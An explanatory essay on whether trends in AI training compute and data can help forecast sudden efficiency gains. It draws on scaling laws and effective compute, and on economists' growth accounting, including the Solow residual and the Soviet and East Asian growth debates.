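# Forecasting sudden efficiency gains in AI from trends in compute and data

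## What the inputs to AI are and what an efficiency gain is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT improve because developers train them with more computing power (compute) and more data, and because developers find ways to get more capability out of each unit of both. Chip sales, building permits and company accounts show the growth in compute and data, which has been steady enough over the past decade to extrapolate. Efficiency gains are harder to predict because they depend partly on ideas, which can come suddenly. Economists make the same distinction for whole economies, and call the growth that measured inputs don't explain the Solow residual. Without fixed definitions, it is hard to discuss whether trends in compute and data can help anyone anticipate a sudden efficiency gain.

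### Training, compute and data

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material, such as good sample answers or problems whose solutions a computer can check, to shape its behaviour and extend its abilities.

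Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. For pre-training a standard language model, a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By this rule, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Compute also depends on data, because training the same model on more text takes more compute.

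Training compute equals the amount a developer spends on it multiplied by the number of operations each dollar buys. It can therefore grow because budgets grow or because better chips make operations cheaper. Neither counts as an efficiency gain here, where the term means a reduction in the number of operations needed.

A scaling law is a fitted equation for what the extra inputs buy. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

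L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting a token. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite model and finite data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, a model ten times larger would halve the model-size term, and halving it again would take another tenfold increase. The loss falls smoothly, but each further reduction takes a larger increase in model size or data, which is why developers keep multiplying their compute instead of adding a little each year.

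The constants are specific to one recipe, meaning a particular network design, training method and quality of data. A forecaster who knows N and D can use the equation to calculate the loss for that recipe, at least within the range where the fit holds, but not to predict when somebody will find a better one.

### A curve that shifts left

An efficiency gain is a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute, the curve for today's recipe rises to the right. When a developer adopts an improvement, the curve moves left because each level of capability now takes less compute. The size of that move is the size of the efficiency gain. Epoch AI's guide *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives two examples of such improvements: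 rotary embeddings, which encode the position of words in a text, and the filtering of training data.

One can also read the shift vertically, as more capability from the same amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The horizontal reading is most useful for predicting how soon a poorer developer could repeat what a rich one has done, while the vertical reading helps predict how good the next large model will be.

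*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines an efficiency gain formally. If a new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old recipe with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if the old recipe needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴ for the same performance, the gain is 4. Without the innovation, the developer would have had to quadruple its compute to get the same result.

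If an innovation shifts the curve left by the same distance everywhere, f is the same at every C and the innovation is scale-invariant. If the curve also tilts, the gain differs between small and large training runs, and the innovation is scale-dependent. When the gain grows with scale, researchers who test the innovation in a small experiment may see very little of its value in a large run.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the cumulative efficiency gain since some base year. It is the amount of compute developers would need to match today's model using base-year methods. Ho and colleagues, who credit earlier work on image recognition for the idea, build it into the scaling law by replacing parameters (N) and data (D) with "effective" parameters and data that grow over time even when the real ones do not. Because compute is about 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute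 is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Researchers use the terms for efficiency gains inconsistently. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the combined compute savings from algorithms, data quality and training techniques, and notes that people often call these savings algorithmic progress. "Software progress" is the better term for the whole, and "algorithmic progress" for the part that comes from algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" in their title for something close to the whole. Two years later, Ho, of Epoch AI, thought the term was probably a misnomer, since much of the saving may come from better data.

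Distillation is a known problem for effective compute. Developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can come near the larger one's performance with a fraction of the compute. This shifts the curve left, but only up to the level the larger model reached. Anson Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let anyone use 10²⁵ FLOP to get a better one. Catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an earlier model, can therefore be much faster than progress at the frontier.

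### What a tenfold gain is worth

Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. Now let somebody find an innovation that, on top of the usual improvements, cuts the compute requirement tenfold at a stroke. Dividing logarithms converts the factor into time:

- against the efficiency trend, log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years;
- against growth in effective compute, log 10 / log 12 ≈ 0.9 years.

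Both lines describe the same innovation, but 2.1 years is the figure for forecasting the cost of a given capability, and 0.9 years is the figure for forecasting the capability of the best models. The 0.9 figure applies to the best models because larger budgets and ordinary improvements would have produced the same effective compute within about eleven months anyway.

These growth rates are round numbers, but plausible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies annual growth of 1.5x for hardware, 2.5x for investment and 3x for algorithms to get 11.25x, then rounds down to 10x to be conservative. The paper warns that the uncertainties multiply too. The efficiency factor is by far the most uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training, was around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. A tenfold gain equals 3.3 years of the trend at 2x a year,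 but only seven months at 50x.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Compute has recently grown faster than the 4x in the example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their day, at 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), which is a doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5x a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2x, which roughly matches the growth in compute, though the figures do not all cover the same years. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) had earlier found slower growth in spending, with the cost of the most compute-intensive models rising 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x).

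The trend is less regular from one model to the next. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100x with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but GPT-5 was an exception. Epoch AI judged that it took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The number of operations in a training run depends on how long the chips ran and how fully the training used them, as well as on how many there were.

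Training compute may not keep growing 5x a year. Training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year, and this accounts for roughly a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and beyond that length a longer run stops making economic sense. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far grown by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Once that share is large, Epoch AI argues, their growth will depend on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

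All these figures are based on estimates, which are rough for closed models because their developers don't publish the details. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs through mid-2025, has 33 entries. Nine are labeled "high-precision", and none of those are from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The plausible range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of four. There is no numerical estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

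When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. When this method was checked against models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). With efficiency growing 3x a year, an error of 2.2x equals nearly nine months of progress, and an error of 5x equals almost a year and a half.

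A more serious problem for detecting sudden gains is that estimating compute from a model's scores requires assuming a level of efficiency. If a company had found a large efficiency gain without disclosing it, its model would score well and the gain would be mistaken for extra compute. Epoch AI declined to infer a compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because progress in algorithms had probably made the true number lower than the scores would imply.

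### Sudden compared with what

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies on abrupt technological change, defines a discontinuity as an advance far above what extrapolation would have predicted. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that separate it from the trend. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that measures starting from zero need separate treatment, since the first scooter of a given make would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that make.

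The calculation requires choosing an earlier rate. The SS *Great Eastern*, a huge nineteenth-century civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship size had been growing exponentially. If one assumes hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as ships get bigger, the lead is only 11 or 13 years, depending on whether one measures tonnage or displacement. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, but of 54 years in the record for the tallest structure standing at the time.

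In AI, a measured efficiency gain can also depend on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models trained with exponentially growing compute. All are Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with a standard refinement called a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. Compared with an LSTM, an older design that benefits less from added compute, the series shows a compute-equivalent gain that grows about 63% a year. Compared with a plain Transformer, the gain stays at 2x. The design doesn't change after the first model, so the gain over the LSTM grows only because the models get bigger.

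Measuring gains in years of progress can also make a large gain look small when a field is moving fast. If efficiency improves 3x a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, so a single innovation would need a gain that large to reach even the moderate category. A thousandfold gain would upend the industry but equal only 6.3 years of progress. For AI, it is safer to give the factor along with the number of years.

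### Three questions for a forecaster

A forecaster may want to know the average rate of efficiency gains over several years, the chance of a jump of a given size within a given period, or the date and size of a particular jump. Answering one of these questions well may not answer the others.

An average efficiency gain of 3x a year could come from small improvements of about 10% a month, or from a single 81-fold jump every four years with nothing in between. Both patterns give about the same total gain after four years, so the average alone doesn't show which one is happening. If the 81-fold jumps came at random, once in four years on average, the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 22%, and even a forecaster who knew that exactly couldn't predict which year a jump would come. That uncertainty is acceptable for someone planning power stations for the next decade, but not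 for someone judging whether a small developer could match today's best model by next spring.

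## How economists separate input growth from productivity growth

By the 1950s economists had assembled long data series on American output, working hours and capital, which clearly showed that output had grown much faster than the inputs. Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, credits Solomon Fabricant with first making this point, in 1954, and recalls that the pioneers were embarrassed by how much output growth the inputs left unexplained. They measured the unexplained part using a method called growth accounting.

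### From a production function to a residual

A production function relates an economy's output to its inputs. The usual form is

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output adjusted for inflation, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) and L is labour, usually measured in hours. F describes how capital and labour combine. A is a multiplier, so if it rises 10%, the same capital and labour yield 10% more output. Economists call A total factor productivity (TFP).

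Over a short period, output changes because A, K or L changes:

ΔY = F·ΔA + MPK·ΔK + MPL·ΔL

MPK, the marginal product of capital, is the extra output from one more unit of capital, and MPL is the same for labour. Dividing everything by Y turns the changes into growth rates, written here as g:

gY = gA + (MPK·K/Y)·gK + (MPL·L/Y)·gL

The two terms in brackets are elasticities. Each is the percentage by which output would rise if that input alone rose 1%. Nobody observes them directly, so growth accounting replaces them with something the national accounts do record. Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, list the assumptions that permit this: doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), firms maximise profit, and the markets for labour and capital are perfectly competitive. A firm in such a market hires until the last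 hour of work adds just as much as it costs. MPL then equals the wage, and MPL·L/Y equals the share of output that goes to workers. The same reasoning applies to capital. With s for these income shares,

gA = gY − sK·gK − sL·gL

Official statistics supply everything on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the Solow residual.

Suppose output grows 5% a year, capital 9% and labour 1%, and that owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%. Capital contributes 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 percentage points of output growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Inputs therefore account for 4.2 of the 5 points, leaving a residual of 0.8.

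### The first American results

Robert Solow (1957), in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*, applied this method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, a period in which output per hour of work roughly doubled. He attributed 87.5% of the increase to growth in A and 12.5% to growth in capital per hour. Other economists had made similar calculations with index numbers since the 1940s, but Solow gave them a theoretical basis by connecting them to a production function.

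Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had reached a similar result a year earlier by comparing 1869–78 with 1944–53. Net national product per head roughly quadrupled between the two periods, and capital per head tripled. Hours worked per head fell about 6%, because shorter hours outweighed the growth in the share of people who worked. Abramovitz weighted labour three to one against capital, in line with their incomes in the 1920s, and found that total input per head rose only 14%. Each unit of input therefore produced about three and a half times as much. When he used the 1870s as the base for the input index instead, input per head rose 44% and productivity still rose 175%.

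The share of growth credited to productivity in these results depends partly on whether one is explaining total output or output per head. In logarithms, Abramovitz's figures attribute about 90% of the growth in output per head to productivity, but only about 48% of the growth in total output, which rose thirteenfold while the population more than tripled. Solow's 87.5% is also for a ratio, output per hour, rather than total output. A forecast of how capable the best AI models will be concerns a total, and inputs explain more of the growth in a total.

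Economists knew so little about what raises productivity that Abramovitz called its large share of economic growth "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the causes of that growth, and he did not claim to have measured technology.

### What else ends up in the residual

Subtraction assigns to A all growth that the measured inputs don't account for. New technology is only part of that.

Economies of scale are another part of the residual. Total capital in Abramovitz's data grew more than ninefold and total hours tripled, and a bigger market allows more specialisation. If the growth of inputs made each input more productive, that gain is counted in A even though the inputs caused it. Baily (1990) describes related theories in which one firm's investment raises productivity at other firms. Capital's share of income would then understate its effect on output. If the true elasticity of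 capital in the example above were 0.5 instead of 0.4, inputs would explain 5.1 points of growth and the residual would be −0.1.

Errors in measuring inputs and output also go into A. Abramovitz thought the usual statistics understated the growth of labour because teenagers and old men made up less of the workforce than before. He thought they also understated the growth of capital because they left out spending on education, health and research. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2000) records complaints that the accounts miss both improvements in product quality and damage to the environment. Leaving out the quality improvements makes A too small, while leaving out the damage makes it too large.

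A also rises when people or machines move to better uses. A farm worker who takes a factory job may produce more in the same hours, although nobody has invented anything. Equitable Growth's *Looking for the roots of total factor productivity growth* cites the economist Charles Jones, who includes the gains made when employers stopped keeping women and black workers out of higher-level jobs. A country can also raise A by adopting methods that others already use. *Krugman and Young revisited*, a survey of the causes of productivity growth, criticizes Paul Krugman for treating such efficiency gains and technical progress as the same thing. In AI, there is a similar distinction between catching up with an earlier model and advancing the frontier.

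Idle capacity is the biggest problem when looking for sudden changes. In a recession, factories produce less but still count as capital, so A falls. In a recovery, it jumps. One postwar American series shows productivity falling 8% between 1945 and 1946, as the economy converted from war to peace, and rising 6% between 1949 and 1950, after a recession. The series had already been corrected for the long-run trend in how intensively firms used their machines. American technology did not get 8% worse in a year, so a jump in the residual over one or two years is poor evidence of a jump in technology.

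### How better measurement shrinks it

That series comes from Jorgenson and Griliches's *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (1967). They proposed that if economists measured output and inputs accurately, hardly any productivity growth would be left to explain. They tested this on the American private economy from 1945 to 1965, correcting one measurement error at a time.

| Estimate | TFP growth, % a year | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
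|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| After combining goods, and labour and capital, by their income shares | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| After correcting the prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| After adjusting for hours and intensity of use | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| After weighting capital by rental value | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| After weighting labour by schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The price correction concerns how statisticians estimate the quantity of capital, which they do by dividing investment spending by a price index. For every kind of structure except roads, the official index tracked the cost of wages and materials instead of the price of the finished structure. If builders become more efficient, those costs can rise while the price of a finished building barely changes. Both kinds of index existed for roads, and between 1947 and 1959 input costs for highway construction rose 67% while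 the price of finished highways rose only 22%. Dividing spending on other structures by input costs therefore understated how much the country had built.

A dollar's worth of machinery that wears out in ten years has to earn more each year than a dollar's worth of land. Weighting capital by purchase price ignores this difference, so Jorgenson and Griliches used an annual rental price for each type of capital instead. They also grouped male workers by years of schooling and weighted each group by its relative pay. In 1939, men with at least four years of college earned nearly four times as much as men with no more than four years of elementary school, so an hour of their work counted for correspondingly more. As schooling spread, labour input grew faster than hours worked.

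The 96.7% figure depends heavily on the starting year, because measured productivity was unusually high in 1945. When the period starts in 1953, the same corrections cut TFP growth from 2.12% to 0.72% a year, and input growth accounts for 79.2% of output growth. The adjustment for intensity of use, which removes 0.45 of the 1.50 points in the table, is the least reliable. It uses the running time of electric motors in factories to estimate how much every sector used its equipment. Jorgenson and Griliches called their reliance on long-term trends in utilisation the study's most serious weakness.

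Edward Denison, who had been compiling his own growth accounts, disputed their conclusion in an examination of their estimates that the official *Survey of Current Business* published in 1969. He too adjusted labour for education, but found a much larger residual. In his later figures for 1948–73, as given on Reed College's teaching page *Case of the Day*, national income grew 3.89% a year. Labour contributed 1.46 percentage points of that growth, capital 0.77 and productivity 1.66, or 43% of the total. Better measurement clearly shrinks the residual, but these studies don't establish that it eliminates the residual.

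A residual of zero would not mean that new ideas had no effect. Jorgenson and Griliches argued that people accumulate knowledge much as they accumulate machines, by paying for it in the hope of a return. On that view, some of what looks like unexplained efficiency results from spending that is misclassified in the accounts.

### Measuring productivity from prices

Economists can also calculate the residual without growth rates for the quantities of capital and labour. Everything an economy produces becomes somebody's income, so if w is the real hourly wage and r is the real annual return on a unit of capital,

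Y = w·L + r·K

Taking growth rates on both sides gives

gY = sL·(gw + gL) + sK·(gr + gK)

Moving the two quantity terms to the left produces the Solow residual there:

gY − sK·gK − sL·gL = sL·gw + sK·gr

TFP growth therefore equals the growth of real wages and of the real return on capital, weighted by income shares. If the same inputs produce more, the extra output has to go to somebody as higher pay or higher returns. Measuring TFP growth from prices in this way is called the dual method. Jorgenson and Griliches state it for any number of goods and inputs, with productivity growth equal to the growth of input prices minus the growth of output prices.

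In the earlier example, suppose income shares stay constant. Total wages and total capital income then both grow 5% a year, the same rate as output. Labour grows 1%, so the wage rises about 4%. Capital grows 9%, so the return on each unit of capital falls about 4%. Weighted by income shares, these changes sum to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, the same residual as before.

The two calculations must agree if all the figures come from one consistent set of accounts. When the figures come from different sources, the dual is a useful check, for instance if a country has good independent data on wages and interest rates but a doubtful estimate of its capital stock. Use of the dual became one of the disputed points in the debate over East Asian growth.

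In highway construction, for example, input costs rose about 4.3% a year and output prices about 1.7%, so on its face the dual implies productivity growth of about 2.6% a year. Jorgenson and Griliches warned that the input cost index probably rose too fast. Measurement errors that understate growth in input quantities also overstate growth in input prices, so switching from quantities to prices doesn't remove them.

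### Three limits, and the replies

Economists can calculate the residual for a given year only after that year's output is in the statistics, though one could argue that its average has been steady enough to extrapolate. Abramovitz found that output per hour had risen at a fairly constant rate since the 1880s, and he considered this perhaps the most significant fact in the record. He left open whether the rise would continue. He also found waves of about twenty years in the growth of output, which seemed to come mainly from surges in productivity or in the supply of resources. Eighty years of data contained only about four of these waves, and he couldn't say whether they were a real cycle or a series of accidents.

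Jorgenson and Griliches treated any part of the residual they could trace to schooling or better equipment as an input with its own statistics. Some of those inputs are predictable. Most of the people who will be working in ten years have already left school or are in it now, so the education of the future workforce is easier to forecast than productivity. Separating out these inputs shrinks the residual but doesn't make what remains any more predictable.

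Growth accounting also gives productivity too little credit when productivity gains cause investment. If A rises, each machine earns more, firms buy more machines, and the accounts record the resulting output under capital. Over the long run, in the standard growth model, capital grows as fast as output. Setting gK equal to gY in the accounting equation gives

gY − gL = gA / (1 − sK)

With TFP growth of 0.8% a year and a capital share of 0.4, output per hour grows 1.33% a year. Growth accounting attributes 0.8 percentage points of this to productivity and 0.53 to capital, although growth per hour could not have continued without TFP growth. The same thing can happen in AI if investors pay for more chips because of a better training method.

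Some economists therefore credit capital only for its growth relative to output. In the example with 5% growth, output per hour rises 4% a year. The usual method attributes 0.8 points of that to productivity and 3.2 to capital, while the alternative attributes 1.33 to productivity and 2.67 to capital. Defenders of the usual method can fairly reply that it was meant only to identify where growth arose, not what caused it. But then a large contribution from capital doesn't show that investment would have been just as high without better technology.

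A more basic objection is that the equation may not describe production at all. Deriving the dual required only the fact that incomes add up to output, not a theory of technology, yet the result has the same form as the growth accounting equation. Felipe and McCombie argue that this undermines the whole exercise. Output and capital in the statistics are sums of money adjusted for prices, not physical quantities, so they fit the income identity by construction. If income shares are stable and wages and returns grow smoothly, a production function will fit such data very well, with coefficients close to the income shares, whether or not the economy has a production function of that kind. The good fit is therefore not evidence that 10% more capital would raise output by 4%.

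Felipe and McCombie call the growth accounting equations truisms. They accept that one assumption behind the equations, that income shares equal elasticities, can be tested, but complain that economists hardly ever test it. They also mention that J. I. Kim and Lawrence Lau tested the method's assumptions in a study of East Asia and rejected them.

Jorgenson and Griliches answered one version of this objection in 1967. The identity makes the value of output equal to the value of inputs, but the quantities can still grow at different rates, so measured TFP growth may be positive, negative or zero. This answers the charge that the result is empty by definition, but not the charge that economists can't infer the technology from the data. Hulten more modestly defends the residual as a simple and consistent way to organise data on growth, despite its flaws.

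The critique matters more for predicting the effect of additional capital, which requires knowing the elasticity, than for measuring past productivity growth. Output per unit of measured input did rise in the United States, whatever one thinks of production functions, and the subtraction shows by how much. AI researchers are better placed to make predictions because they can keep a training recipe fixed, change the amount of compute or data, and measure the loss directly, instead of inferring an elasticity from how income is divided between labor and capital.

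### What happens if A stops growing

A forecaster who accepts the elasticities can use the method to answer conditional questions, such as what would happen if A stopped growing in the economy with 5% growth. Output growth would drop at once to 4.2% and then keep falling, because investment comes out of output and capital can't go on growing 9% a year while output grows 4.2%. If investment stays a constant share of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, output growth falls to about 2.6% after ten years and eventually to 1%, the growth rate of labour.

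Even if productivity (A) kept rising 0.8% a year, output growth would slow to about 3.6% after ten years and eventually settle at 2.3%, because capital was initially growing faster than output. An economy that grows mostly by adding capital will therefore slow down whether or not productivity keeps rising, but it will slow more sharply if productivity stalls. Krugman's 1994 warning about East Asia rested on diminishing returns of this kind.

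The forecaster has to supply the future path of A in both calculations. The same historical accounts are compatible with A stalling next year or jumping 20%, because the equation doesn't link A to the past growth of K and L. Forecasting a change in A requires another equation for what makes it grow, which growth accounting doesn't provide.

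## What growth accounts did and did not foresee in past economies

Economists have used growth accounts, which describe the past, to make predictions, most famously about the Soviet Union and East Asia. Output grew very fast in both places. According to the accounts, most of this growth came from using more inputs, so some economists concluded that it would have to slow down. Economists call growth from using more inputs extensive, and growth from getting more out of each input intensive.

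### The Soviet slowdown

*Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's survey of Western research, reports that the Soviet economy grew 4.2% a year between 1928 and 1985. Combined inputs grew 3.2% a year, accounting for 76% of the growth, and total factor productivity grew 1.1% a year, accounting for the other 24%. The capital stock grew 6.9% a year. Hours worked grew 1.8% a year, faster than the population, because the state put nearly every adult to work. By 1980, workers equalled 86.6% of the population aged 15 to 64, compared with 70.9% in the United States.

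The split between inputs and TFP depends on the assumed return on capital. Soviet accounts recorded no market return, so Western economists had to assume one to weight capital against labour. For 1960–70, a return of 12% gives TFP growth of 1.51% a year, while a return of 6% gives 2.14%.

In the late 1950s, the best-known Western forecasts extrapolated output. The economist Calvin Hoover wrote in 1957 that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one by the early 1970s. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Congress in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing 8% or 9% a year, the gap would be dangerously narrow by 1970. In January 1964 the CIA reported that Soviet growth had dropped from between 6% and 10% a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5% in 1962 and 1963. Bad harvests explained much of that drop, but growth recovered only partly afterward.

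Krugman claims in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) that economists had used growth accounting to predict the Soviet slowdown long before it became obvious. The history in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) only partly supports him. Abram Bergson of Harvard, the leading scholar in the field, was still cautiously optimistic in 1961 because the Soviet government could set the rate of investment by decree. Most specialists expected some slowdown, but one wrote in 1966 that it had come so suddenly, "like a horse going lame", that it surprised many of them, himself included.

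The CIA's figures from 1967 show why the first slowdown could not be foreseen from input growth. Output growth fell from about 6.5% a year in the late 1950s to about 4.5% in the early 1960s, while TFP growth fell from 2.8% to 0.6%. Subtracting TFP growth from output growth gives combined growth in capital and labour of 3.7% before the slowdown and 3.9% after it, so the whole slowdown was in TFP.

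Growth accounting worked better from then on. Bergson came to see that without productivity growth, the Soviet Union could maintain its growth rate only if capital grew faster than output, which required investing an ever larger share of output. In constant prices, Ofer's figures show that share rising from 14% in 1950 to 33% in 1980. It couldn't rise forever, because consumers and the army needed the rest. By the late 1960s, Western specialists widely expected the problem to get worse unless the Soviet system changed fundamentally. Soviet growth still looked respectable by Western standards at that point, but the forecast came true. GNP growth fell from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% in the early 1980s.

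The forecast gave no date, though. It was compatible with a crisis in 1970 or in 1995, and the specialists admitted they couldn't tell whether the government would reform the economy or let it stagnate. Krugman concedes that economists didn't predict the collapse.

### Two explanations for the same data

Economists still disagree about why Soviet growth fell. The usual accounts assume that the elasticity of output with respect to capital stays fixed however much capital a country has. Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, dropped that assumption and used a production function of this form:

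Y = A · [δK^ρ + (1 − δ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here δ sets the weight of capital and ρ determines how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ equals 1, capital's elasticity is constant, as in the usual accounts. If σ is below 1, capital's elasticity falls as capital per worker rises, because more machines are of little use without more people to run them.

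Suppose the elasticity of output with respect to capital starts at 0.6, capital grows 8% a year and labour grows 1%. Inputs then contribute 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 points of growth. Capital per worker doubles in about ten years. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.4, this doubling cuts capital's output elasticity to about 0.35, and the same input growth contributes only 3.4 points. Output growth falls by 1.8 points even though productivity is rising as fast as before.

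Weitzman estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) at about 0.4 for Soviet industry, with TFP growing steadily at about 2% a year. Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, likewise found that the declining marginal product of capital could account for the slowdown over 1950–87 while TFP growth stayed constant. They argued that the Soviet Union had relied on capital no more than Japan or South Korea had, but could substitute it for labour much less easily.

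Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in their statistical work. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, explains that their equation made the level of technology jump from one decade to the next, when only its growth rate should have changed. Correcting this raised the estimate of σ from 0.37 to 0.75. The corrected estimates also have TFP growth falling from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to 1.35% in the 1960s, 0.61% in the 1970s and −0.14% in the 1980s, though with much larger margins of error.

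In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism. Their revised model still gave a low σ, but according to Saul it also showed a strong decline in TFP growth, so it supports both explanations. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare himself thinks the data show that technical change slowed but provide almost no information about σ.

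Bergson had already shown how much the residual depends on σ. In one of his calculations for the goods-producing sectors, it falls from 3.6% a year in the 1950s to 0.3% in 1970–75 if σ is 1, but only from 1.4% to 0.5% if σ is 0.5. One reason to doubt the lowest values of σ is that Weitzman's estimates imply that capital's share of income in Soviet industry fell from 80% in 1950 to 27% in 1978, which is hard to believe. But Weitzman wrote in 1983 that it wasn't possible to choose between the two explanations using statistics alone, and Ofer agreed.

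If Weitzman was right, a forecaster who knew σ could have calculated the later slowdown from the input figures, but those figures alone would not have been enough if productivity growth was failing. Even in hindsight, nearly four decades of annual data haven't settled which explanation is right. AI developers may face a similar problem. In the scaling law, adding parameters doesn't reduce the error from limited data, so a developer with plenty of chips and too little text would get less and less from each new chip even if efficiency kept improving at a steady rate.

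### Krugman's warning about East Asia

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew so fast from the 1960s to the 1990s that most economists assumed their productivity was rising rapidly. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) checked this assumption against censuses, wage surveys and national accounts. Birth rates had fallen and more women had taken jobs, so the number of workers grew faster than the population. In Singapore, this accounted for 2.6 percentage points of the 6.6% annual growth in output per head. Workers had also become much better educated, and Singapore's investment rose from 11% of GDP in 1960 to 47% in 1984.

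| Economy | Output per head, % a year | Output per worker, % a year | Workers with at least some secondary schooling | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 27% to 71% | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 16% to 66% | 0.2 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 27% to 75% | 1.7 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 6.8 | 5.5 | 26% to 68% | 2.1 |

The TFP figures come from the 1995 version of the study and leave out agriculture for South Korea and Taiwan. They are respectable, but Young found that some Latin American and rich countries had matched them over equally long periods.

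Krugman used these results, together with similar ones by Kim and Lau, to argue that East Asia would slow down as the Soviet Union had. His most convincing evidence was the limits on how far inputs could rise. The employed share of Singapore's population had risen from 27% to 51% and could not double again. Investment had passed 40% of output, and a share of 70% would be absurd. This argument holds whether TFP growth was 0% or 2%, because it depends only on those limits. Krugman still expected East Asia to outgrow the West for at least another decade, but not at its recent pace.

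The size of the residual matters more for how far growth would eventually fall. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, measured TFP growth with the dual method, which uses wages and returns on capital. His estimates were close to the usual ones for South Korea and Hong Kong, but higher by 1 percentage point a year for Taiwan and by more than 2 for Singapore. He found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant, whereas it should have fallen steeply if the country had accumulated capital as fast as its national accounts recorded, with almost no productivity growth.

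Fernald and Neiman (2003), in *Measuring Productivity Growth in Asia*, traced about two-thirds of the Singapore gap to differing estimates of payments to capital. They attributed these differences to imperfect markets, including large profits above the normal return on capital. Neither method measures technology cleanly when firms earn such profits.

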